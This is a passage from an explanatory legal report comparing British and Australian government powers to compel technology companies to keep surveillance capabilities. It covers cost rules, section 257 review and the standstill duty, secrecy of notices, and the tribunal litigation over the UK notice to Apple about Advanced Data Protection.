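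The company still bears some of the financial risk. A notice that requires a company to keep communications records must state how much the government will contribute to the cost, but the Act does not require this in a technical capability notice. The government also does not have to contribute when a company expands or changes its network for commercial reasons. Under a similar rule, a compute provider might have to pay to extend an oversight feature to every new data centre it opened, which would be a large cost for a fast-growing company.

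The minister can reduce the total cost by developing one system for several companies, which could remove some of the duplication caused by ordering each company to act separately.

In Australia, section 317ZK sets a more generous default, under which the company should neither profit from a notice nor bear the reasonable costs of complying, unless it agrees otherwise. A person named in the notice negotiates the terms for the government. If the negotiations fail, an arbitrator decides the terms. If the two sides cannot agree on an arbitrator, the communications regulator appoints one when the company is a carrier or carriage service provider, and the Attorney-General does so in other cases.

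However, the Attorney-General can remove these protections by declaring that they would be against the public interest. The Attorney-General must first consider the burden on the company, among other things. The constitution still requires the government to give just terms when it acquires property, but many engineering costs may not involve an acquisition. An Australian company can therefore normally expect to recover more than a British one, but it has no guaranteed minimum.

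Who pays also affects how carefully a government chooses its demands. A ministry that pays most of the bill has a reason to drop a capability it seldom uses. If the company pays, the ministry loses that reason, and the company will probably pass the cost on to its customers.

### Who does not get a say

Neither country requires the government to consult a company's users, though ministers in both must take them into account. The government could hardly consult users about a secret notice, but the company's interests are a poor substitute for those of its users. The company may care most about cost, while a journalist who uses its service cares most about protecting a source's identity.

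Competitors have no right to comment either. They may gain customers if a notice damages trust in the company that receives it, or lose them if it makes people distrust the whole industry. Under Britain's code, the minister may let a company tell another operator about a notice likely to affect the other operator's systems, but the Act gives that operator no right to be consulted. In Australia, the Communications Minister must consider the effect on the telecommunications industry as a whole but does not have to ask anyone in it.

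Ministers in both countries can also order a company to do work in another country without consulting that country's government. In Britain, the minister learns about conflicts with foreign law mainly from the company. The company's lawyers can explain the foreign law, but they cannot speak for a government that objects to the notice on diplomatic or security grounds.

The public can comment on the general rules for notices but has no say in what a minister asks a particular company to build. The Home Office invited public comments on the draft British code for 12 weeks from October 2024, and both Houses of Parliament had to approve the accompanying regulations. An industry-wide duty would go through this kind of open process before it bound anyone.

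## Review and challenge after a notice is given

A company that objects to a British notice can send it back to the minister for review, and it does not have to carry out the disputed part during the review. Amendments in 2024 require the company, until the review ends, to keep whatever ability it already has to help the authorities. Apple and others object that this lets the government hold back security improvements worldwide. In Australia, a company contesting a notice already in force has to go to court or complain to a watchdog.

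### Sending the notice back

Under section 257 of the Investigatory Powers Act, a company can refer all or part of a notice back to the Secretary of State. *The Investigatory Powers (Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2018* give the company 28 days to do so. The company only has to consider a requirement unreasonable and does not have to show that the Secretary of State broke the law.

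Suppose a notice requires a messaging company to supply communications records quickly and to build a way of removing encryption. If the company refers only the encryption requirement for review, it can put off that work until the minister finishes the review, but it must still meet the records requirement in the meantime. It must also keep complying with any warrants it receives.

When the minister adds requirements to a notice, the company gets another chance to ask for a review, but only of what has changed. When the minister renews the notice, the company can ask for a review of all of it, including requirements it accepted two years earlier.

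### The Board and the Commissioner

The minister must consult two outside reviewers before deciding. The Technical Advisory Board considers the technical requirements and what they would cost the company. A Judicial Commissioner considers whether the referred part of the notice is proportionate. Both reviewers must let the company and the minister give evidence and must send their conclusions to both parties.

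The Commissioner can set a deadline for evidence, and both reviewers can ignore anything that arrives late. This makes it harder for either side to drag out a review.

*The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025* changed the Board's membership. It must have at least thirteen members:

- at least six from companies that can receive notices, or from bodies that represent them
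- at least six from agencies that can apply for warrants or authorisations, or from bodies that represent them
- at least one independent member, who chairs the Board.

The 2025 regulations removed the Board's fifteen-member maximum and require equal numbers from industry and the agencies, so far as is reasonably practicable. A review meeting needs at least seven members, with three from each side and one independent. The government dropped a plan to reduce the Board's minimum membership to seven after people warned that a smaller Board might struggle with its workload and hear fewer points of view, according to its consultation response, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*.

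The agencies and industry have equal numbers on the Board, so the agencies cannot outvote industry, but the industry members may work for the company's competitors. The Act requires the Board to consider a notice's financial consequences for the company, but not to assess whether the notice would make users less secure. That question falls mainly to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, as part of proportionality. Under the *Notices regime code of practice*, the Commissioner has a separate panel of technical advisers, which should help with this.

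### The decision and the second approval

The minister can revoke the notice, vary it or confirm it. The minister must consider both reports but does not have to follow them.

After a review, the minister needs the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the most senior Judicial Commissioner, to confirm or vary the notice. Any Judicial Commissioner can approve an ordinary notice, and revoking a notice requires no approval. Under section 258, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner applies the same tests as for a new notice. If the Commissioner refuses, the minister gets written reasons but cannot ask a more senior Commissioner to approve it.

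Without this approval, a review by the minister who gave the notice would be a weak form of appeal. The requirement would make it very hard for a minister to confirm a notice that a Commissioner had already called disproportionate. A minister can more easily override an adverse report from the Board. For example, if the Board thinks the work will cost £50 million but the minister has credible evidence that it will cost £20 million, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner may well accept the minister's view as reasonable.

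One weakness is that the same judge could advise on the notice and then approve it. The Act requires the minister to consult "a Judicial Commissioner", a term that includes the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. One passage of the code also assigns the proportionality assessment to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The final approval would be a stronger check if a different judge had written the earlier report.

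### Time limits

The 2025 regulations give the minister 180 days to complete the review, starting on the day of the referral. The minister, a Judicial Commissioner and the company can extend this period by any length if all three agree, so the company can block an extension.

Within the overall review period, the minister has 30 days to decide after receiving the reports from the Board and the Commissioner. If they report on different days, the 30 days start with the later report. The minister can extend the 30 days alone in exceptional circumstances, such as a terrorist attack or the appointment of a new Secretary of State, but not beyond the end of the overall review period.

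Neither the Act nor the regulations set a separate deadline for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to approve the decision. They also do not automatically cancel a notice if the minister misses a deadline. The minister would be breaking the law, but the company might have to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to challenge the delay.

### The standstill duty

Before the 2024 amendments, a company could refer a notice for review and then change its service while the review was under way. For example, it could have launched end-to-end encryption before the minister reached a decision, and the access that the notice was meant to protect might have been permanently lost. The Home Office gives this reason for the new rule in a factsheet, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* (2024).

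Under the standstill duty, a company that has referred a notice for review must not make any change that would have "a negative effect" on its capability to help with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. The duty covers only the services and systems the notice relates to. The company does not have to build anything new during the review, and it can still change its products in ways that do not reduce existing access.

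The effect therefore depends on what the company could do before it received the notice. A messaging company that already uses end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, so it has no access to preserve and can keep its encryption during the review. A company that holds its customers' keys and wants to give them up has to wait until the review ends.

The same would be true if a government applied a standstill duty to compute providers. Suppose a notice requires a provider to keep its ability to see roughly what its customers' jobs are doing, but the provider plans to move to hardware that hides customers' code and data even from the provider's own staff. It would have to postpone the move on the affected systems during a review, even if customers wanted the new hardware to protect their models from theft.

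The code allows routine security patches during the review, but section 257 itself has no exception for them. The Home Office promises in the factsheet that it would never stop a patch, and it is hard to see why a minister would want to block an ordinary bug fix. Still, a company that fixed a flaw the authorities relied on would have to depend on the code and the government's assurances.

The government can seek an injunction to enforce the duty, subject to the same limits on companies abroad as for the notice itself.

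### An example with dates

Suppose a company stores customers' phone backups and holds the keys to them. It plans to introduce end-to-end encrypted backups on 1 June. On 1 March, the government gives it a notice requiring it to remain able to produce readable backups and to build a tool for searching them. The company refers the whole notice for review on 20 March.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
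| 1 March | The government gives the notice. |
| 20 March | The company refers it. The standstill duty and the 180-day review period begin. |
| 28 March | The company's right to refer the notice would have run out at the end of this day. |
| 17 August | This is the last day on which both reports can arrive and still leave the minister a full 30 days. |
| 15 September | The review period ends, and the minister must have decided by now unless all three parties have agreed an extension. |

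The minister may have to decide sooner. If the Board reports on 1 July and the Commissioner on 10 July, the 30 days end on 8 August. In exceptional circumstances the minister could extend that deadline alone, but only as far as 15 September. If the later report arrives on 1 September, the minister has only until 15 September, not the full 30 days.

During the review, the company does not have to build the search tool. But it cannot launch the encrypted backups on 1 June, because it could then no longer produce readable backups in response to a warrant. It can fix bugs, redesign the app and add encryption to a video-calling service that the notice does not cover. If the police bring a warrant for a customer's backup in July, the company must help as it did before.

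If the minister revokes the notice on 15 September after the review, the notice will have delayed the company's launch by three and a half months. The Act gives the company no specific right to compensation for the delay.

### Advance warning of changes

The 2024 amendments also created the notification notice, which requires a company to tell the government about certain changes before making them. The government can give one only to a company that has already provided help under the Act. Before giving one, the minister must consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate.

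Notification notices have fewer safeguards than capability notices. They do not need a Judicial Commissioner's approval, they do not expire after two years, and a company cannot refer one for review under section 257. The government can justify this difference by arguing that a company only has to supply information, but early knowledge of a new security feature gives officials time to prepare a capability notice.

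Each notice comes with a confidential list of the services it covers. The company has to report only a "relevant change", which the 2025 regulations define as one that would have a material effect on its ability to help under the Act. Examples include:

- a change to how long it keeps data
- a change in its ability to provide communications data lawfully
- a change in its ability to provide the content of communications lawfully
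- the closure of a service.

Whether an effect is material depends partly on the number of warrants the company receives, the importance of the data, the type of service, and the company's customers and market share. According to the code, cutting data storage from six months to five can have a material effect, and so can selling the company to a new owner.

Under the 2025 regulations, a company does not have to report any changes if it serves no more than 10,000 people and does not intend to serve more. It also does not have to report a fix for a software defect that leaves the software's intended functions unchanged. Under the code, adding encryption is not such a fix, so a company may have to report it.

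These exclusions apply only to notification notices. The standstill duty has its own definition, which covers any negative effect and has neither exclusion.

The company must notify the government "a reasonable time" before the change. The code leaves the period open because a large redesign needs more warning than a small adjustment. The government then has ten working days to ask for more information. It cannot use a notification notice to stop the change, and the company can go ahead without its consent.

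### Is this a veto?

Companies have objected mainly to the combination of the two new rules, notification notices and the standstill duty. The government can learn of a planned security feature through a notification notice and then give the company a capability notice before the launch. If the company asks for a review, the standstill duty stops it from launching the feature until the review ends. In *The Investigatory Powers Amendment Bill*, the trade association techUK objected that no judge approves the notification notice. In a separate submission, techUK accepted that the bill contained no express power to block products but argued that it would amount to an indefinite veto in practice.

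Apple (2023) had made a similar argument before the government introduced the bill, objecting that it could issue "secret extra-judicial injunctions" against new security technology before anyone had properly reviewed the notice. Apple also pointed out that the 2018 list of obligations does not limit a notice to users in the UK. A company that runs one system for all its customers might therefore have to delay an improvement everywhere. By January 2024, Apple was warning that Britain could "secretly veto" protections for users globally, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns Proposed UK Law Could 'Secretly Veto' Global User Protections*. Four civil liberties groups also opposed the bill.

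Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, replied in a Commons committee in March 2024 that "we are not stopping companies doing anything" and that the government only wanted to keep its existing ability to protect people (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 18*, 2024). The Home Office had earlier defended the standstill duty as a way to avoid a gap in access without prejudging the review. In its consultation response, the government added that notices had operated for decades with no demonstrable effect on innovation. Outsiders cannot check this because companies must keep their notices secret.

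Tugendhat's answer is accurate for most product changes, but it does not address Apple's point about encryption, because a company that must preserve its access to customers' data on a service cannot introduce end-to-end encryption there.

Apple's description also omits that a Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice before the minister can start a standstill. The commissioner might do so without hearing from the company or an independent engineer.

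Calling the standstill "indefinite" was easier to defend before the 2025 regulations, which let a company refuse to extend the review beyond 180 days. Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2025) argued that the draft regulations left a loophole, because the minister could still prolong the standstill by not acting on a company's appeal. The 180-day limit seems to answer most of this objection. But the Act ends the standstill only when the minister "has reviewed the notice", so on a literal reading, a minister who missed the deadline would prolong the standstill. A minister who revokes a notice can also give the company another, after a new consultation and approval.

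The standstill duty's effect outside Britain is harder to assess. A company might launch new encryption everywhere except Britain and argue that it could still help with British warrants. The government could reply that these warrants sometimes concern people abroad. The duty has no exception for foreign users, so the company would be taking a legal risk.

Dan Jarvis raised the industry's worries about a veto in the 2024 debate, when he was an opposition spokesman. In 2025, as a minister, he took the regulations through the Commons. He told MPs that companies should not be able to remove investigators' powers unilaterally by changing their technology, according to Hansard's *Draft Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025* (2025). The committee approved the regulations without a vote.

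A six-month delay is tolerable for some features and serious for others. If criminals are already stealing backups from a company's servers, its customers remain at risk while the review continues. The government could reduce this risk by finishing urgent reviews early, but the regulations set only a maximum length and include no faster procedure.

### The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

A company can also challenge the giving or varying of a notice, including a notification notice, at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whose members are judges and senior lawyers independent of the government. The Tribunal can demand any information it needs.

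The Tribunal decides whether the government acted lawfully, whereas a company can ask for a section 257 review simply because it finds a requirement unreasonable. A challenge at the Tribunal does not automatically suspend the notice, but the Tribunal can make interim orders. The losing side can sometimes appeal to a court. The Office of Senator Wyden's *Bipartisan congressional letter to UK IPT on Apple backdoor* (2025) cites press reports that a private hearing listed for 14 March 2025 was Apple's challenge to its notice.

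Individuals and campaign groups can complain too, but they first need some reason to think that a notice exists.

### Courts and complaints in Australia

Australian law has no equivalent of the section 257 review. The expert panel can assess a proposal only before the Attorney-General gives a notice, and no tribunal can reconsider the merits afterwards.

In Australia, a company can ask the High Court or the Federal Court for judicial review. The constitution gives the High Court its power to review ministers' decisions, so Parliament cannot abolish that power. But the Assistance and Access Act excluded decisions about notices from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, which offers a simpler procedure and a right to written reasons. A company may therefore have to argue, without a full explanation of the decision, that the Attorney-General made a legal error.

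On most points, the court would ask whether the Attorney-General could reasonably have been satisfied that the notice was proportionate and feasible. The company has a better argument under the ban on systemic weaknesses, because the court could decide for itself whether the notice breached the ban. The ban also means that a notice cannot stop a company from fixing a systemic weakness, which might help a company that wanted to make a security improvement the government opposed.

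Starting a court case does not suspend the notice, so the company must comply, persuade the court to make an interim order or risk a fine. The notice could also expire before the court rules, and the Attorney-General might have replaced it by then.

Complaining to an oversight body costs a company less than going to court, but the remedies are weaker. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security handles complaints about ASIO, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about the federal police. Complaints about a state police force may have to go to a state oversight body. The Inspector-General and the Ombudsman can investigate and recommend changes, but neither can cancel a notice.

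The Ombudsman cannot investigate a minister's actions. A company could complain that the police misdescribed its technology when they asked for the notice, but the Ombudsman could not examine the Attorney-General's decision to give it. The Inspector-General can examine a minister's actions only as far as an inquiry into the intelligence agency requires.

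## Secrecy of notices and what may be disclosed

A company that receives a notice in either country usually cannot tell its customers about it. Australia can imprison people who reveal a notice, but it lets companies publish how many they have received, and its government publishes a yearly count. In Britain, revealing a notice is not in itself a crime, but there is no official count. The UK government refused to confirm the notice to Apple for almost two years, until the tribunal ruling of November 2026, although newspapers around the world had already described it.

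### Britain's duty of secrecy

Under section 255(8) of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a company that receives a notice must not disclose the notice's existence or contents to anyone without the Secretary of State's permission. The duty also binds the company's staff and contractors. It has no end date, so a company probably cannot reveal an expired notice. It does not bind journalists or other outsiders who learn of a notice.

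The UK government's code of practice lists people the minister might let a company tell about its notice, including a contractor helping to build the capability, another operator whose systems the work will affect, and other companies with their own notices. In exceptional circumstances, the minister may also let the company tell a regulator. The company needs no permission to speak to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner or another Judicial Commissioner.

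The list also includes lawyers advising on a possible court case, so a company seems to need the minister's permission before it can ask outside lawyers how to challenge the minister's own notice. A minister would struggle to justify a refusal, but by asking, the company reveals to the government that it may sue.

Under section 255(10), the government can enforce the secrecy of a notice by bringing a civil case for an injunction or "any other appropriate relief". A company that defied an injunction could be in contempt of court, which can lead to a fine or prison, but only because it had disobeyed the court. Section 255 does not make disclosure itself a criminal offence, though press coverage of the Apple notice often described it as one. The confusion may come from interception warrants, which the Act does make it a crime to reveal.

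The civil remedy for breaching secrecy dates only from the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, which added the secrecy duty to section 255(10). That subsection originally covered only the duty to comply with a notice. The limits on enforcement against companies abroad also apply to the secrecy duty, but notification notices have a separate secrecy rule without those limits.

An injunction is most useful before a company speaks. Once the news is out, a court can do little to make it secret again.

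### Prison and published totals in Australia

Section 317ZF of Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 makes unauthorised disclosure a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It applies to companies, their employees and contractors, and officials who handle the notices. The offence covers voluntary requests, both kinds of compulsory notice, and the consultation before a capability notice.

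Australia's secrecy rule also covers information that a notice does not exist. Some companies publish a statement that they have received no secret orders and plan to delete it if one arrives, so that customers can infer what happened. An Australian company that did this would take a serious legal risk.

Australia's exceptions are broader than Britain's because a company can disclose information to get legal advice about the powers without asking permission first. It can also do so to carry out the notice, take part in court proceedings about it, or give information to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security or the Ombudsman. For any other disclosure, it can ask the authority that gave the notice for permission.

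A company may also publish how many requests, assistance notices and capability notices it received over a period of at least six months, but it may not break the figures down by agency. For example, a cloud company that received one capability notice in March could report a total of one for January to June, without describing the work. Its customers would then know that a notice existed, which is what the UK government tried to keep secret in Apple's case.

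### Who counts the notices

Under section 317ZS, Australia's Home Affairs Minister must publish each year the number of requests and assistance notices that police forces and commissions gave, and the number of capability notices meant to help them. The report must also name the kinds of serious offence involved. The figures exclude the intelligence agencies, so a report of zero capability notices would not prove that no company had received one.

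Britain has no equivalent. Judicial Commissioners approve every capability notice, so their office, IPCO, should know how many there are. But the main table of powers in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) has no line for them. The table covers many other powers, and lists 3,058 targeted and 27 bulk interception warrants. It also includes powers that nobody used that year, so the missing line does not mean that ministers gave no notices.

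IPCO gives only a general explanation for gaps in its statistics. It tries to avoid partial or misleading figures and may publish less where it cannot provide context, particularly about the intelligence agencies. In previous years the Commissioner wrote separately to the Prime Minister about details too sensitive to publish. He did not do so for 2024 because he could cover everything in the report, so the count does not seem to be in a secret annex either.

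Freedom of information requests are unlikely to fill the gap. The 2024 amendments gave information from or about IPCO an absolute exemption. The Home Office, when asked about the Apple notice, would neither confirm nor deny that it held the information. The Information Commissioner upheld that response in February 2026 because the request concerned bodies dealing with security matters (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

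A national total of notices would be of little use to criminals because it names no company. A small total could reveal more. If it rose from zero to one in a year when a company suddenly withdrew a security feature, people would guess that this company had received the notice. Australia publishes totals despite this risk, at least for notices that help the police.

### The case for secrecy

The UK government's main argument for secrecy is that criminals who learn what the authorities can do will change their behaviour or switch to another operator. Suppose a gang can choose among five messaging services and the police can intercept messages on three of them. If the government published the names of the companies with notices, the gang would learn which three services the police can intercept and could use the other two.

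The same reasoning explains why the government refuses to comment even when there is no notice. If ministers denied every false report and stayed silent about the true ones, their silence would confirm them. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a policy of neither confirming nor denying works only if the government applies it consistently, and traces its use for the interception of communications back to the nineteenth century.

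Secrecy can also protect a company that receives a notice from losing customers to a rival that has not received one. If notices were public, companies would have a strong commercial reason to fight every one, including those they now accept.

This is a good case for hiding which ordinary services the police can tap, but a less convincing one for hiding a notice that affects a famous product. In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, argued that the details of any scheme for access to encrypted data would probably become public anyway. According to Martin, they also thought that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew about it. GCHQ wanted this access, so its officials' doubts about the need for secrecy carry some weight.

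### The case against it

People cannot protect themselves from a risk they do not know about. A journalist who stores notes in an online backup might keep them elsewhere if she knew the company had to be able to read them. The campaign group Liberty (2026), which is challenging the British powers, argues that the public deserve to know when the government's actions undermine their privacy and safety. It cites an estimate that about 40 million people in the UK use iCloud.

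Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer at Royal Holloway, University of London, distinguishes this kind of notice from a live surveillance operation. Revealing one can warn the suspect, but a notice that can remove an encryption service from millions of users is closer to a public policy. The distinction is sound, though it does not justify publishing every technical detail.

Secrecy also makes it hard for legislators to oversee how notices are used. When an MP raised the Apple notice in Parliament in 2026, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, declined to respond on grounds of national security. MPs had approved the general rules, but they could not find out how the government was applying them to Apple.

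Foreign governments can also be unaware of a notice. In February 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that she had learned of the reported demand on Apple from press coverage. The notice reportedly covered users worldwide, and her letter expressed "grave concern" about Americans' data. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal quotes the letter in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025).

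Two members of the US Congress later told the Tribunal that Apple had asked the UK government for permission to discuss the matter in Washington. According to their letter, which the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quotes, the UK let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but prohibited it from giving Congress further details.

### April 2025: the claim could not stay secret

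Apple took a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in early 2025. The government asked the judges to keep secret what they called the "bare details" of the case, meaning its existence, its subject and the names of the parties. The judges agreed for the time being, because refusing at once would have revealed the information before the government could argue for keeping it secret.

The judges listed a private hearing for 14 March, publishing only the case number and their own names. On 5 March, the government asked them to remove these details too, so that nobody outside would know of the hearing. The judges refused, calling a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step", although they accepted that it might be justifiable in exceptionally rare cases.

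At the hearing, the government relied on a witness statement from Lucy Montgomery-Pott, the head of the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit. Open justice, a basic principle of British law, normally requires courts to name the parties. The Tribunal had to balance this principle against rule 7 of its rules, which forbids it to disclose information in a way that would harm national security or the public interest.

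The judges held that they had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless it was irrational, for example because of a serious mistake in logic or method, or involved some other legal error.

The government lost even on that test, which strongly favoured it. On 7 April 2025, the judges ruled that publishing the bare details would not harm national security. They gave their reasons in a private judgment for the parties, so outsiders do not know exactly why the government lost.

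The decision revealed only that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to give capability notices. The judges expressly refused to say whether the press reports were accurate, and the Home Office continued to neither confirm nor deny the notice, as Computer Weekly reported. The judges also told members of Congress that the Tribunal had no power to let Apple speak to them.

The Tribunal then planned to hear much of the case in public on "assumed facts", meaning that judges suppose certain facts are true, decide the legal questions in public, and later apply their answers to the real facts in private. The Tribunal had used this method for cases about the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* welcomed the open hearing but called the government's refusal to confirm the notice "unsupportable".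 However, if the assumed notice differs from the real one, the public may hear detailed arguments about an order that was never made.

### November 2026: the notice could not stay secret either

The question of whether the parties could say publicly that Apple had received a notice came up again on 17 September 2026, when a different panel, with one judge from the 2025 case, heard argument on it. By then, Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals had their own case, and Apple had brought a second claim to replace its first.

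The Home Office gave evidence that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the order. But The Times had reported that "Home Office sources" confirmed it, and the Financial Times had quoted senior British officials discussing it. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no government source, but it gave the Tribunal no details of the investigation. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Office also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any damage.

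The judges started from the usual rule that courts should respect the government's assessment of national security. But they relied on a 2025 High Court decision, which held that this respect depends on confidence in how the government prepared its assessment. In that case, the court had found that MI5, the domestic security service, had given false evidence. The decision also requires a party that relies on a policy of neither confirming nor denying to tell the court about any arguable departure from the policy and say whether anyone authorised it.

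The Tribunal concluded that the newspaper briefings took place and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers authorised them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The judges had to infer this because no official admitted it. The inference is reasonable because several reports cited government sources over many months and the Home Office gave little detail about its search for those sources.

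The judges treated Apple's permission to brief senior US officials as another clear departure from the policy. They also found that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, and pointed out that people could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot. Britain's adversaries would therefore learn nothing from official confirmation that they could not find elsewhere.

On 19 November 2026, the Tribunal ruled that the Home Secretary had failed to show that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. The judges then stated that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary for a barristers' chambers whose members represented both sides, gives the same account of the national security ruling.

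Keenan and Basri describe this as the first time a court or tribunal has confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The precedent is important, but much of the reasoning depends on the government's own conduct. A future tribunal could accept the government's usual argument without contradicting this ruling if officials had briefed nobody and the press had never found out, which is probably the case for most companies with notices.

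The ruling also leaves it somewhat unclear how far judges must defer. In April 2025, the Tribunal considered itself bound by the Home Secretary's view unless it contained a legal error. In another case that year, it treated the assessment as its own to make, while giving great weight to the government's opinion. The Administrative Court Blog observes that Rule 7 imposes the duty on the Tribunal but does not specify whose assessment should prevail.

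### What is still secret

The Tribunal divided the September hearing into three parts. The Home Secretary's lawyers attended all of them.

| Part of the hearing | Apple | The campaign groups | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Present | Present | Could attend |
| Private | Present | Excluded | Excluded |
| Closed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Jason Beer, a barrister appointed by the Tribunal, argued for the interests of whoever was absent. Apple knows what its notice requires, but it could not hear everything the government told the judges about the harm of revealing those requirements. The Tribunal issued a separate judgment for each part. The open judgment contains the substance of the decision, and the private and closed judgments add details that the judges concluded they could not publish without damaging the public interest.

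The notice's contents are still secret. The judges agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security, but not that every detail had to stay hidden. They will decide later which parts to release. They have not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Much of that hearing can take place in public. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the Tribunal can decide the first two entirely in the open. One concerns whether the power extends to interception outside the UK, and the other whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Both are mainly questions about what the Act means, so the judges can answer them without revealing how Apple would have to change its systems.

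After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. This description will make it harder for the government to argue that a similarly general one from Apple would endanger national security. But the government may still be able to avoid further disclosure by ending the case. As Martin reports, the Tribunal has noted that ministers can withdraw or settle proceedings if they do not want to depart from their policy.

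## The notice to Apple and Australia's record of use

The UK's capability notice to Apple is well known, but the government does not publish a count of the others. Australia does publish a count, and it includes no capability notices.

### What Advanced Data Protection does

iCloud stores people's photos, notes, files and phone backups on Apple's servers. Under iCloud's standard protection, Apple holds the keys to this data and can decrypt it when the police bring a warrant.

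Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that removes this ability. Martin explains that the setting generates and stores the keys on the customer's own devices, so Apple never holds them.

The setting covers ten kinds of iCloud data, including backups, files, photos and notes, according to KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026). Another fifteen kinds are end-to-end encrypted by default.

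### January to August 2025

On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice the month before. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's later summary, the article described a demand for a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, with no known precedent in a major democracy. The demand reportedly covered Apple's users worldwide. The newspaper's sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption.

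The Post expected Apple to stop offering encrypted storage in the UK instead of breaking its promises to users. The newspaper added that withdrawing the service would not satisfy the demand for access in other countries.

Later that month, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK. It told existing UK users that they would have a period to turn the setting off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple presumably had to ask them because it did not have the keys to their data. The setting stayed available in every other country.

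Apple has not said why it withdrew the setting. The Record points out that if the reason was a notice, the law would have prohibited Apple from saying so. Apple did say that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any of its products and never would.

The US government objected quickly. On 25 February Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that forcing Apple to create a back door into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. She also ordered a legal review. Two days later, President Trump met the British Prime Minister and then told The Spectator, "We told them you can't do this." He compared the demand to something "you hear about with China".

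The same day, the US Vice President complained that British restrictions on free speech were affecting American technology companies. The Prime Minister replied that Britain would not want to "reach across US citizens" and that it did not do so. He was talking about speech, but a notice covering Apple's users worldwide would have reached many US citizens.

Apple took its case to the Tribunal early in 2025, and Privacy International and Liberty filed their own complaint in March. WhatsApp asked to join both cases, which suggests it saw a risk to its own service, but the Tribunal refused. In July, the judges told the government and Apple to agree on a set of assumed facts for a seven-day hearing in early 2026.

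By then the government was reportedly looking for a way out. On 20 July, the Financial Times quoted an official in the UK's technology department as saying that the Home Office "is basically going to have to back down". On 19 August, Gabbard posted on X that the UK had "agreed to drop its mandate" for a back door into the encrypted data of American citizens. The post had more than three million views, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

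Gabbard's announcement concerned only Americans. It left open whether Britain still wanted access to the data of its own residents or of Apple users in other countries.

### A second notice and a second claim

On 1 October 2025, the Financial Times reported that the UK had issued a new order in September. This one targeted "British users", in the newspaper's words. Two senior British government figures told the paper that the US administration was no longer pressing the UK to rescind the order.

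*UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story published in the Jerusalem Post in November 2026, also describes a second notice limited to UK customers but dates it to July. September is probably right, because the Financial Times reported the notice within weeks.

The Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 because of a change of circumstances. This fits the press reports, since Apple would have had little reason to keep fighting a notice that the government had withdrawn. But the Tribunal did not say publicly what had changed.

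After the dismissal, Apple said it still could not offer the Advanced Data Protection setting in the UK and was "gravely disappointed", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple would not say whether it planned to sue over the revised order.

Apple sued again in July 2026. The campaign groups' case was due for a full hearing that December, but after Apple sued, the parties agreed that December was impractical. They now expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

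Besides raising the questions about interception abroad and customer security, Apple argues that the government did not consult it properly and that the notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The last argument is also a test of the British approval system, because the Home Secretary could not lawfully have given the notice unless a Judicial Commissioner had already accepted that it was proportionate.

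The case has moved slowly. By the hearing, people in the UK will have been without the setting for about two years, and no court will have decided whether either notice was lawful. If the government gave the second notice in September 2025, it will expire in September 2027, perhaps only a few months after the hearing, unless the government renews it.

### What is confirmed and what is only reported

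In November 2026, the Tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. It did so mainly because so many people already knew about the notice, and it did not confirm most of the other details reported in the press.

| Claim | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| The Home Secretary has given Apple a capability notice | The Tribunal confirmed it |
| Apple is challenging the notice | The Tribunal confirmed it |
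| The notice requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the authorities | A government spokesperson said so after the ruling |
| The first notice covered users worldwide | Press reports |
| Britain dropped its demand for Americans' data | Gabbard announced it, but the UK government did not confirm it |
| The second notice covers only UK users | Press reports |
| Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection because of a notice | Press reports and the timing, but Apple has given no reason |

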